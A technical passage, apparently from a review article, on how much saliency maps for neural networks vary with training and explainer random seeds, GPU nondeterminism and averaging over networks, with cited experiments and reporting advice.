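A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In the balanced version of LIME described above, each coefficient is the difference between two averages, each over half of the $N$ masks. If the outputs within each half have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the coefficient has a random error of about

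$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 1000 masks, the error is about 0.013. Two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.03 and 0.02 would appear in the wrong order in more than a quarter of runs. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.3 would almost always come first. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

To measure the effect of the explainer's random seed, Bansal and colleagues kept each network fixed and compared the map for one seed with the maps for four others. They used 1735 ImageNet photographs and four networks, two ordinary and two adversarially trained. LIME used 50 superpixels per image.

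| SSIM between explainer seeds | LIME | Optimised mask |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The optimised masks varied because Bansal and colleagues started each search from a random mask. Fong and Vedaldi's original method starts from a circle, which removes this source of variation. But a circle also favours objects in the middle of the picture, so the results may be repeatable partly because the method assumes where the object is.

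Adversarial training helped the optimised masks most, probably because the search for a mask follows the network's gradients, which are smoother after adversarial training. On one photograph of a couch, the mask settled within about 10 steps for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 but was still fluctuating near the end of 450 steps for the ordinary one. For LIME, the improvement did not appear consistently under other similarity measures. Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether their training methods, which were meant to steady input gradients, would help LIME or SHAP.

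Changing the explainer seed affected the location a LIME map highlighted more than how well the map predicted the network's behaviour. On GoogLeNet, the average error in locating the main object was 0.33, and the error for a single image typically varied by 0.15 between seeds. Bansal and colleagues also revealed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the class probability rose. This score averaged 0.58 and varied by only 0.05 between seeds for a single image. Averaging over a whole dataset removes most of this variation, so a method's average score can stay steady even when its map for a particular patient or photograph changes from run to run.

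*Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of LIME. It reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed, and compares the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.889, equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. Two variants that fill the hidden areas with realistic content instead of a plain colour scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723. Realistic filling may address the worry about unfamiliar images, but it did not make the maps more repeatable here.

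The two LIME results are compatible because SSIM compares local patterns over the entire image, including superpixels with small, noisy coefficients, while the rankings cover only the most important superpixels. An average correlation of 0.88 between runs on one network would also be a natural upper limit for comparisons between networks. If LIME maps from two networks correlate at 0.80, most of the difference from 1 could come from LIME's sampling.

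Occlusion needs no random numbers, but the user has to choose the patch size. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the patch width from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 gave an SSIM of 0.92 for GoogLeNet and 0.96 for ResNet-50. When they compared a width of 29 with widths from 5 to 53, the SSIM fell to 0.62 and 0.82. Patch sizes vary between papers, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons* uses patches 12 pixels wide. Two teams that choose different sizes can therefore get different occlusion maps from the same network and image.

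### Separating the two seeds

The image studies of retraining do not show how much of the variation in LIME or sampled SHAP comes from the network and how much comes from the explainer. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately on tabular data. They used Kernel SHAP and a related method that samples feature orders, neither of which uses gradients. Their models ranged from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables.

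SHAP hides a feature of a loan applicant by replacing its value with values from a sample of other people, called the background. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the explainer seed determined which 100 people made up the background. For each source of variation, they made five explanations per person and compared every pair.

On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, retraining usually changed the explanations more than a new explainer seed did. On two datasets with about 45,000 people each, changing the explainer seed had the larger effect. Larger datasets probably make training runs more alike, which leaves the explainer as the main source of disagreement. But the study compares only four datasets, which also differ in other ways, so size may not be the only reason.

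The explainer's effect was large enough to matter to a credit applicant. With FT-Transformer on the largest credit dataset, two runs of the explainer on the same trained model gave different top three features in 49% of comparisons and a different top feature in 43%. On the small diabetes dataset, the figures were 30% and 6%. The SHAP values usually changed very little, but many features had nearly equal values, so a slight change was enough to reorder them.

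The model classed one applicant as a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Such cases were not typical of that dataset. For the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

More computation helps, but which computation to add depends on where the randomness comes from. The diabetes data have eight features, so there are only 256 combinations of hidden features, and Kernel SHAP evaluated them all. When Hwang and colleagues also used the entire training set as the background, nothing random remained and the disagreement between runs rounded to zero. The smaller credit dataset has 16 features and 65,536 combinations, of which Kernel SHAP evaluated 1024. For neural networks on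 these data, the top three features still differed between two runs in about 9% to 13% of comparisons with most background methods, even with the full training set as the background.

A more repeatable background can also change the explanation. Replacing the training data with a small set of typical rows chosen by K-means greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the largest credit dataset, 89% of the K-means explanations had top three features that differed from those found with the full background, compared with 6% for randomly chosen backgrounds.

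Image software often fills hidden areas with one fixed colour, so the background is no longer random. The number of combinations is a bigger problem, since 32 superpixels can be shown or hidden in more than four billion ways. The closest case in the study is a heart dataset with 278 features, where two runs on the same neural network gave different top three features in 78% to 84% of comparisons. The rate for images may differ, but it would be unwise to assume that sampled SHAP maps are repeatable without checking.

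### How much of the claim survives

The claim that perturbation-based methods are more stable holds for occlusion and exact Shapley values when a weight change hardly affects the model's outputs on the image and all the altered copies the method uses. Methods that rely on sampling come close to this stability only if they use the same samples before and after the change. Optimised masks may change abruptly even under these conditions.

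The evidence does not show that perturbation-based methods as a group are more stable than gradient-based ones when a network is retrained. Last-layer Grad-CAM was more stable than LIME on photographs. On brain scans, occlusion was more stable than gradient times input but not than guided backpropagation. Contrary to the usual claim, plain gradient maps are more stable than LIME and sampled SHAP across repeated runs on one fixed network, because the gradient map is exactly repeatable while random sampling adds variation to the other two.

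## What does fixing the random seed achieve?

Fixing the seed makes a program draw the same pseudo-random numbers each time it runs. With the right settings on the same machine, this can reproduce a network and its saliency maps exactly. But the maps still depend just as much on the choice of seed.

### What has to be fixed

A training program often uses several random number generators, and each needs its own seed. PyTorch's official documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy, and warns that some programs create further NumPy generators that need their own seeds. TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism* describes a single command that seeds Python, NumPy and TensorFlow together.

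PyTorch can use several worker processes to load and prepare images in parallel. According to an answer in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, the main process shuffles the images, but each worker uses its own seed for random crops and flips. Changing the number of workers can therefore change how an image is cropped, even if the main seed stays the same.

Seeds do not control how a graphics processor (GPU) does its arithmetic. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, can time several convolution algorithms and use the fastest, which may differ from run to run. Some algorithms also add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. The user has to turn off each behaviour separately.

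| What can change | How to fix it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and dropout masks | Seed the framework |
| Order of the training images | Give the data loader a seeded generator |
| Augmentation | Seed Python, NumPy and every worker, and keep the number of workers |
| Choice of GPU algorithm | Turn off cuDNN benchmarking |
| Order of additions on the GPU | Require deterministic algorithms |
| Samples drawn by LIME or SHAP | Set an explainer seed |
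| Software and hardware | Record the versions and the GPU model, and reuse them |

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different software or hardware. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), Morin and Willetts set all the seeds and drew 100 random numbers. The mean and standard deviation of these numbers sometimes differed between TensorFlow versions, between platforms, and between the CPU and the GPU.

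Anyone who has the trained weights can skip the rows about training, but computing a gradient map still requires a backward pass. PyTorch lists three implementations of transformer attention that are deterministic in the forward pass but, by default, not in the backward pass. A transformer's prediction can therefore be identical across runs while its gradient map varies. Requiring deterministic algorithms prevents this, unless the user chooses the warning-only option, which still lets the nondeterministic code run.

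*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the number of images processed together can change the order in which a GPU combines partial sums, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) examines this effect in image generators. An image's saliency map may therefore differ slightly when the image is processed alone rather than in a batch of 32. The difference is usually invisible, but a ReLU unit extremely close to its switching point could make it larger.

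### How rounding differences grow during training

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and the differences are tiny at first. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, shuffled a million random numbers and added them again, which changed the total by less than $10^{-12}$. They then trained a small network 1000 times on a graph of scientific papers, with identical inputs and only one nondeterministic operation. All 1000 runs ended with different weights. When both training and prediction used deterministic algorithms, the outputs did not vary.

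The networks in that experiment were not identical, but after only ten passes through the training data, their outputs differed by a few parts per million on average. Training an image classifier for longer can turn an equally small difference into a large one.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. They then changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained again with everything else the same. In one pair, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch and by 10.42 points after the third. Both networks finished at about 90%, but pairs trained this way disagreed on about one test image in ten, as often as networks with entirely different seeds.

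| What varied between runs | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by one bit | 10.6% |

A simple approximation shows how this can happen. Gradient descent replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. If two copies of a network differ by a small amount $d$ and see the same batch, their difference after one step is about

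$$d' \approx (I-\eta H)\,d$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, the step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$. The difference grows if the curvature is negative or if $\eta h$ is greater than 2. At an invented growth rate of 10% per step, a difference of $10^{-9}$ would reach 1 after about 217 steps. This is just over two epochs with the batch size that Summers and Dinneen used.

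A linear classifier's loss is bowl-shaped, with no negative curvature, so a suitable learning rate keeps small differences small. In experiments, flipping one bit in a linear model changed none of its test predictions. Adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

Training length also affects how closely the effect of a tiny weight change matches that of a different seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the gap was larger, with disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of images for the altered weight and about 8.5% for different seeds.

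### Hardware and software

In a large network, small arithmetic differences can cause nearly as much variation as changing the seed. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with every seed fixed but with ordinary, nondeterministic GPU software. Two of these networks disagreed on 14.68% of the test images. When they made the software deterministic and varied the seeds instead, the disagreement was 14.89%. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.1 percentage points in either case, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that networks trained with the same seeds differed this much.

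Zhuang and colleagues also tested Google's TPUs, chips that add numbers in a fixed order. With all seeds fixed, the accuracy did not vary between runs. They then put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and changed only the order of the images within it. The order would not matter in exact arithmetic, but the networks made different predictions because the chip added the same gradients in a different order.

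Deterministic training can be slow. On one type of GPU, Zhuang and colleagues found that it took 1% longer for MobileNet and 85% longer for VGG-19. In the worst case, a small network with large filters took about seven and a half times as long on an older GPU. The deterministic settings may also leave some operations nondeterministic. Shanmugavelu and colleagues received an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation, and concluded that PyTorch's documentation may be wrong or incomplete. A practical check for determinism is to train twice for a few hundred steps and compare the weights bit by bit.

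These settings apply to one type of hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that networks trained on two GPU models can have similar accuracy but very different predictions, even with deterministic operations on both. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that this happens because each device splits long sums in its own way and may translate the same operation into different instructions. *mlf-core* (2021), a framework for deterministic training, therefore logs the hardware so that others can rent the same type.

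In some cases, training can now give exactly the same results on GPUs from different manufacturers. *CertiSum* (2026) keeps every stage identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for a 4-bit number format. But loading the saved weights is a much simpler way to regenerate a saliency map than repeating the training.

### Fixing only the initial weights

The experiments on rounding and hardware measured predictions, not saliency maps. Woerl and colleagues tested input gradient maps by training ResNet18 networks from the same initial weights but letting the choice of batches vary. Sharing the initial weights raised the average SNR from 0.694 to 0.830, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity between two networks' maps from about 0.33 to 0.41. The varying part of the maps was still larger than the shared part, and individual networks highlighted different places.

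Some of the improvement may come from the shared initial weights rather than the data. The weights on a corner pixel that is black in every training image keep their initial values, so networks that start from the same weights may have more similar maps at that corner. This similarity counts as signal in the SNR, although different initial weights would produce a different pattern there.

The improvement seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's finding that any one source of randomness produces the full variation. Short training may explain the difference, since Woerl and colleagues used a fast schedule and Jordan found that fixing some of the sources reduced the variation in accuracy when training was short. The maps may also retain traces of the initial weights that don't affect predictions. No experiment here distinguishes between these explanations. The gain of 0.136 is also smaller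 than the difference in SNR between some of the ResNet18 training recipes, so its exact size matters little.

### Repeatable maps can still be fragile

Suppose that half of all seeds produce a network that relies on a dog's ears and the other half produce one that relies on its muzzle. If every team uses seed 42 and deterministic software, every team's map highlights the ears, and the correlation between their maps is exactly 1. The map is repeatable, but half of the other seeds would produce one that highlights the muzzle.

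Repeatability is still valuable because it lets others check a published map and lets a programmer find out whether a change in the map came from a bug. It also allows a fair comparison of saliency methods, because researchers can apply Grad-CAM and LIME to exactly the same network.

Comparisons between training settings are harder to control. If a researcher trains one network with 20% dropout and another with 50%, using the same seed, and their maps differ, dropout may be the cause. But training is unstable enough that a change to one bit could have produced a similar difference. The researcher needs to train several networks at each rate to see whether maps differ more between the two rates than within each one. Separate seeds for initialisation, data order and dropout also help, because with one shared generator, adding a layer can change every random number drawn afterwards.

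A fixed seed also makes it easy to present a lucky result as a typical one. Suppose a network's map highlights a tumour under only 20% of seeds. A team that trains the network with ten different seeds has an 89% chance of getting at least one such map ($1-0.8^{10}$), and could publish that map with the seed that reproduces it.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, object to choosing seeds in this way for certified robustness, the share of test images for which software can prove that no small change would alter the prediction. Across ten networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, the standard deviation of this share was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Le and Cao argue that picking the best network treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that a lucky seed may do less well on new data, even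 though the proofs do apply to the chosen network. On photographs of Mars, networks with a high share on one half of the test images did not reliably have a high share on the other half.

The same reply applies to saliency maps meant to reveal something about a disease, but it is weaker for an audit of one particular network.

### A reporting protocol

A useful report lets readers regenerate the published map and see how much it would change after retraining. To make the map reproducible, researchers should publish the trained weights, the preprocessed input image, the class being explained and the settings of the saliency method, including the layer for Grad-CAM or the patch size for occlusion. They should compute the map in evaluation mode unless dropout is part of the method. For LIME and sampled SHAP, they should fix the explainer seed for the published map, then rerun the method on the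 same network with other explainer seeds to measure how much the map varies without retraining.

For the second purpose, researchers should train several networks with seeds chosen in advance and report all of them. Valerio and Ticona took a similar precaution by saving their choice of reference network with a timestamp before computing any results on the external test images. For their example images, they took those whose prediction margin was closest to the median for the class. This rule leaves less room to select an attractive picture.

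Valerio and Ticona trained only the classifier heads and kept the networks beneath them fixed, which let them train all the heads in 6.2 minutes. The high agreement between their maps therefore does not show whether maps would still agree if someone retrained the whole network.

The similarity between networks needs reference levels from the same method and images. Here is an invented example:

| Maps compared | Average correlation |
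|---|---|
| Same image, same network, different explainer seeds | 0.90 |
| Same image, different networks | 0.60 |
| Different images of the same class, different networks | 0.45 |

An agreement of 0.60 between networks is weaker than it looks. Maps of different images already reach 0.45, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle. The agreement between networks is only a third of the way from this floor to the ceiling of 0.90. If the floor were 0.05, it would be about two thirds of the way. For a method without random steps, the ceiling is 1, apart from rounding. Maps from a network with randomised weights provide another useful floor.

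Researchers should also report the spread across images, because maps can be similar on average even when some change completely. They should put images on which the networks predict different classes in a separate group, because a different prediction can itself change the map.

A team that can train only one network can still publish the network's weights and the explainer seed. But it has no estimate of how the map varies with the training seed, so it should present the map as a description of that network only.

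## Does averaging over networks give a steadier map?

Researchers can train several networks with different seeds and average their saliency maps for the same image. The average keeps what the maps share, while random differences partly cancel. Noisy methods need dozens of networks to produce a steady map this way, so researchers have also looked for ways that take less computation.

### The square-root rule

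Write the map of network $i$ as $M_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is the average over infinitely many training runs and $e_i$ is that network's own deviation, with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. If the runs are independent, the variances of the deviations add up, so the sum of $n$ of them has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The averaged map therefore has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and

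$$\text{SNR}_n = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\;\text{SNR}_1$$

The table applies this rule to Woerl and colleagues' ResNet18 results on Imagenette. The similarity columns give the expected cosine similarity between two maps, each averaged over a separate group of networks.

| Networks averaged | Input gradient: SNR | Similarity | Last-layer Grad-CAM: SNR | Similarity |
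|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 2.36 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 3.34 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.78 | 7.47 | 0.98 |
| 26 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 12.05 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 3.23 | 0.91 | 12.94 | 0.99 |

An SNR of 3 would take 26 networks for the input gradient, 2 for Grad-CAM, 10 for LIME and 61 for SHAP. The input gradient figure is slightly too low, because the average of 30 maps still contains some noise, which is counted as signal in the measured SNR. Subtracting this noise lowers the SNR from 0.589 to $\sqrt{0.589^2 - 1/30} \approx 0.56$, which raises the number of networks needed to about 29.

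The rule fails for deviations that all the networks share. If a tenth of the noise variance is common to every network, averaging can improve the SNR by at most a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may well share some such noise. Woerl and colleagues also point out that averaging over seeds does not remove the influence of the architecture and the training settings.

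The choice of what to randomize also matters. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, data order or dropout masks. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest agreement about the most important features. On images, agreement differed less between the three sources of randomness. A group of networks that all start from the same weights may therefore miss much of the variation.

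Signed maps should keep their signs until after averaging. Suppose the gradient at a background pixel is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 30 networks then typically has a magnitude of about 0.18. If we take absolute values first, the average is about 0.80, and adding more networks does not shrink it toward zero.

### Getting more out of each trained network

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks would give a single network that is cheap to run, but it usually fails because hidden units can appear in any order. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

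$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

Swapping the units doesn't change the function. But if two training runs produce the units in opposite orders, averaging their weights makes every incoming weight zero, and the averaged network always outputs zero.

Ley and colleagues instead generate extra networks from a few trained ones and average the outputs. One of their methods is to make 50 or 100 noisy copies of each network, as described earlier. The other, mode connectivity, looks for a curved path between the weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ of two networks along which the training loss stays low:

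$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The path starts at $\omega_1$, ends at $\omega_2$ and bends towards $\theta$. For each batch, the training program picks a random point $t$ on the path and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. After training, every point on the path is a usable network. Ley and colleagues also combined the methods by adding noise to networks sampled along the path.

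They trained 1000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the initial weights, and divided them into groups. They then measured how often two groups produced the same top five features, with the same signs, for the same person. The table shows the results for SmoothGrad with four trained networks per group.

| Dataset (features) | One network | Four networks | With noise | With paths | With both |
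|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (6) | 29% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 57% | 75% | 76% | 82% | 83% |
| Home equity loans (23) | 6% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit (70) | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Default Credit (90) | 0% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |

For input gradients on the home equity loans, ordinary averaging needed 12 trained networks to reach about 40% agreement, while the combined method needed 2. But with DeepSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, the paths lowered agreement on German Credit from 27% to 22%. Agreement on all five features was rare in the two datasets with the most features, and images have thousands of times as many inputs.

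The methods save training but require more computation for each prediction. Ten trained networks with 50 noisy copies each make 500 networks to run. Ley and colleagues suggest distilling such a collection into one network, but that network would have its own training seed, so its map might again vary with the seed.

More agreement is not always better. Ley and colleagues found that agreement could keep rising with the noise level even as accuracy fell, so they limited the noise to levels that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

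### Noisy copies of one network

NoiseGrad needs only one trained network. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiply every weight by a random factor close to 1, compute the map, and average over $M$ such copies:

$$E_{\text{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} E(x;\, W\odot\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1,\sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ is any saliency method, $W$ is the trained weights and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. They recommend about ten copies and enough noise to remove 5% of the network's accuracy advantage over random guessing. For a network with 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, this means raising $\sigma$ until accuracy falls to 86%.

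Bykov and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-9, using 256 images of handwritten digits placed on photographic backgrounds. FusionGrad, also in the table, adds noise to both the weights and the image.

| | Top pixels in the box around the digit | Faithfulness | Largest change under image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
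| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

The largest improvement is in the last column, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. The network stays the same, so the result does not show whether NoiseGrad would produce the same maps after retraining.

Some differences between seeds would probably remain because, as with dropout, multiplying a zero weight by a random factor leaves it at zero. If two inputs are always equal, a network that learned $f = x_1$ keeps a map close to (1, 0), and one that learned $f = x_2$ keeps a map close to (0, 1). Adding noise to the weights would not help either, because the noise averages to zero. Averaging over noisy copies can only smooth out a network's local irregularities.

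Still, local irregularities account for some of the disagreement between seeds. On the home equity loans, Ley and colleagues made 20 copies of each network, adding noise only to the first layer's biases. Averaging over the copies raised the share of top five features on which two separately trained networks agreed, including the sign, from about 0.62 to 0.74.

### Averaging weights during training

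Averaging weights from successive steps of one training run is safe because the hidden units keep their order. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) update a running average of the weights after every batch. At the end of each epoch, they replace the network's weights with this average and continue training from there. A variant updates the average only after unusually large steps.

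Madhyastha and Jain tested this on text classifiers with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different seeds. With ordinary training, an average of 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds.

Weight averaging reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by an average of 72%, though this figure does not measure how much the explanations varied. On a set of hospital notes about diabetes, the standard deviation fell from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but the average accuracy of the convolutional networks also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%.

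The attention weights became more alike too. In one comparison, their relative entropy, which measures how far apart two distributions are, fell by about 60%. But relative entropy can fall simply because the attention is spread more evenly. If one network gives two words the weights (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9), the relative entropy is 1.76. For (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it is 0.08, even though the two networks still rank the words in opposite orders.

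Flatter attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the networks also agreed more on which words were in the top 20%, both for input gradients and for LIME. Madhyastha and Jain repeated the attention experiments with 100 seeds and saw a similar pattern. These results are more relevant than a test with altered inputs, because the networks had different seeds. But all the networks started from the same pretrained word vectors, which may have made them agree more than image networks trained from scratch would.

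### SmoothGrad's trade-off

SmoothGrad also needs only one network, but adds the noise to the image. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, prove upper bounds on what this gains and costs. The gain concerns stability when one training example changes. For image noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their bound on the instability of the map shrinks in proportion to

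$$\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)}$$

where $\beta$ limits the curvature of the training loss and $c$ sets the size of the learning rate. The cost is that the map moves away from the plain gradient by up to $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the weights. Doubling the noise doubles this second bound.

The earlier network $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+b)$ shows what happens at the extreme. With very strong noise, each unit is on for about half the copies, so the map approaches

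$$0.5\,(1,1) + 2.5\,(1,-1) = (3,-2)$$

for every input and every moderate value of $b$. The map is then extremely stable, but no longer explains any particular input.

Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the plain gradient. This differs from faithfulness to the network, because the plain gradient can be a poor guide to how the network's output changes when a larger part of the image changes.

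The experiments compared pairs of ImageNet networks that differed in training images, training recipe or architecture. They measured the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's map. Random selections would have an overlap of about 0.005.

| Difference between the networks | Overlap, gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad | SSIM, gradient | SSIM, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
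| Training images (two separate sets of 500,000) | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.227 |
| Training recipe | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.179 |
| Architecture (ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer) | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.140 |

SmoothGrad increased the overlap by a factor of about two or more, but at an overlap of 0.122, the maps still share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Smoothing helped Grad-CAM less. With different training images, it raised the overlap from 0.110 to 0.158 but lowered SSIM from 0.872 to 0.846.

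None of these pairs differed only in the seed, and studies that did isolate the seed had mixed results with SmoothGrad. It hardly helped on photographs in the experiments of Woerl and colleagues, but Arends and colleagues found it the most consistent method on ECGs. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* compared ten networks that make predictions from DNA variants. The scores' median standard deviation relative to their average was 0.38 for the input gradient and 0.41 with SmoothGrad, so smoothing made them slightly less consistent.

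### Training for smoother gradients

A network can also learn smoother gradients in the first place. Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a block that blurs the feature maps $A$ of an early layer:

$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma * A)$$

The fixed filter $G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map separately. A learned 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the blurred maps, and the block adds the result to the original maps so fine detail can still pass through.

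On Imagenette, the researchers measured how much the input gradient changes relative to the logits. Adversarial training worsened this measure from 2.74 to 2.88, and adding blurring brought it back to 2.77. By this measure, the combination was steadier than adversarial training alone, but no steadier than ordinary training. However, the combination made the maps more alike when the researchers added noise to the images.

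Accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the blur. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such a large loss for a cleaner map.

People preferred the smoother maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate maps of small images on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. The ratings show that the maps are convincing but not that they are correct, especially since the blurred networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on both datasets.

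All the stability tests in the main study changed the image and kept the network fixed. Meyer and colleagues retrained their networks when they tested weight decay and smoother activation functions, but only on tabular data. It is still an open question whether adversarial training with blurring makes maps recur across seeds.

### What an averaged map describes

The main objection to averaging over networks is that the averaged map describes a group, while the user may have only one network. In the example with two equal inputs, half the networks use $x_1$ and half use $x_2$, so the averaged map is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for every network in the group.

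Averaging can hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose that one of 30 chest X-ray networks relies on a hospital's metal token and the other 29 do not use it. In the averaged map, the token is only a thirtieth as bright as in that one network's map. If that network is the one in use, its own map is far more informative than the average, even if it is unsteady across seeds.

For questions about the data, the averaged map is better, because both inputs predict the label. Woerl and colleagues saw something similar when they generated images to maximise a class score. Images optimised for 20 networks together were often cleaner than those optimised for a single network, and appeared to show more complete features of the class. A map of the standard deviation should still accompany the average, because (0.5, 0.5) could also come from networks that all use both inputs equally.

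The objection disappears if the whole group is in use and its output is the average of the networks' logits. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives,

$$\nabla_x\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i(x)\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla_x S_i(x)$$

so the averaged input gradient is exactly the input gradient of the deployed system. This does not hold for every kind of ensemble. If the system averages probabilities, networks that are very confident contribute almost nothing to its gradient. If it takes a majority vote, its output jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient at all.

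In the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues, the networks vote on each prediction, and the ensemble abstains when the vote is too close. With ten networks each, different ensembles agreed on every test prediction they made across seven datasets, and in most cases abstained on only 1% to 5% of inputs. Saliency scores were also more consistent between ensembles than between single networks. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested a stricter rule, under which an ensemble answers only if all its members agree. Increasing the ensemble from two networks to five and then ten made the predictions more stable but left more cases without an answer.

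Deployed ensembles are often small. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) attributes this to cost, response time and licensing, and notes that small ensembles still vary randomly from one to another. For saliency maps, the square-root rule suggests that if a company retrained all ten networks of an ensemble like the ResNet18s above, the old and new input gradient maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.78.
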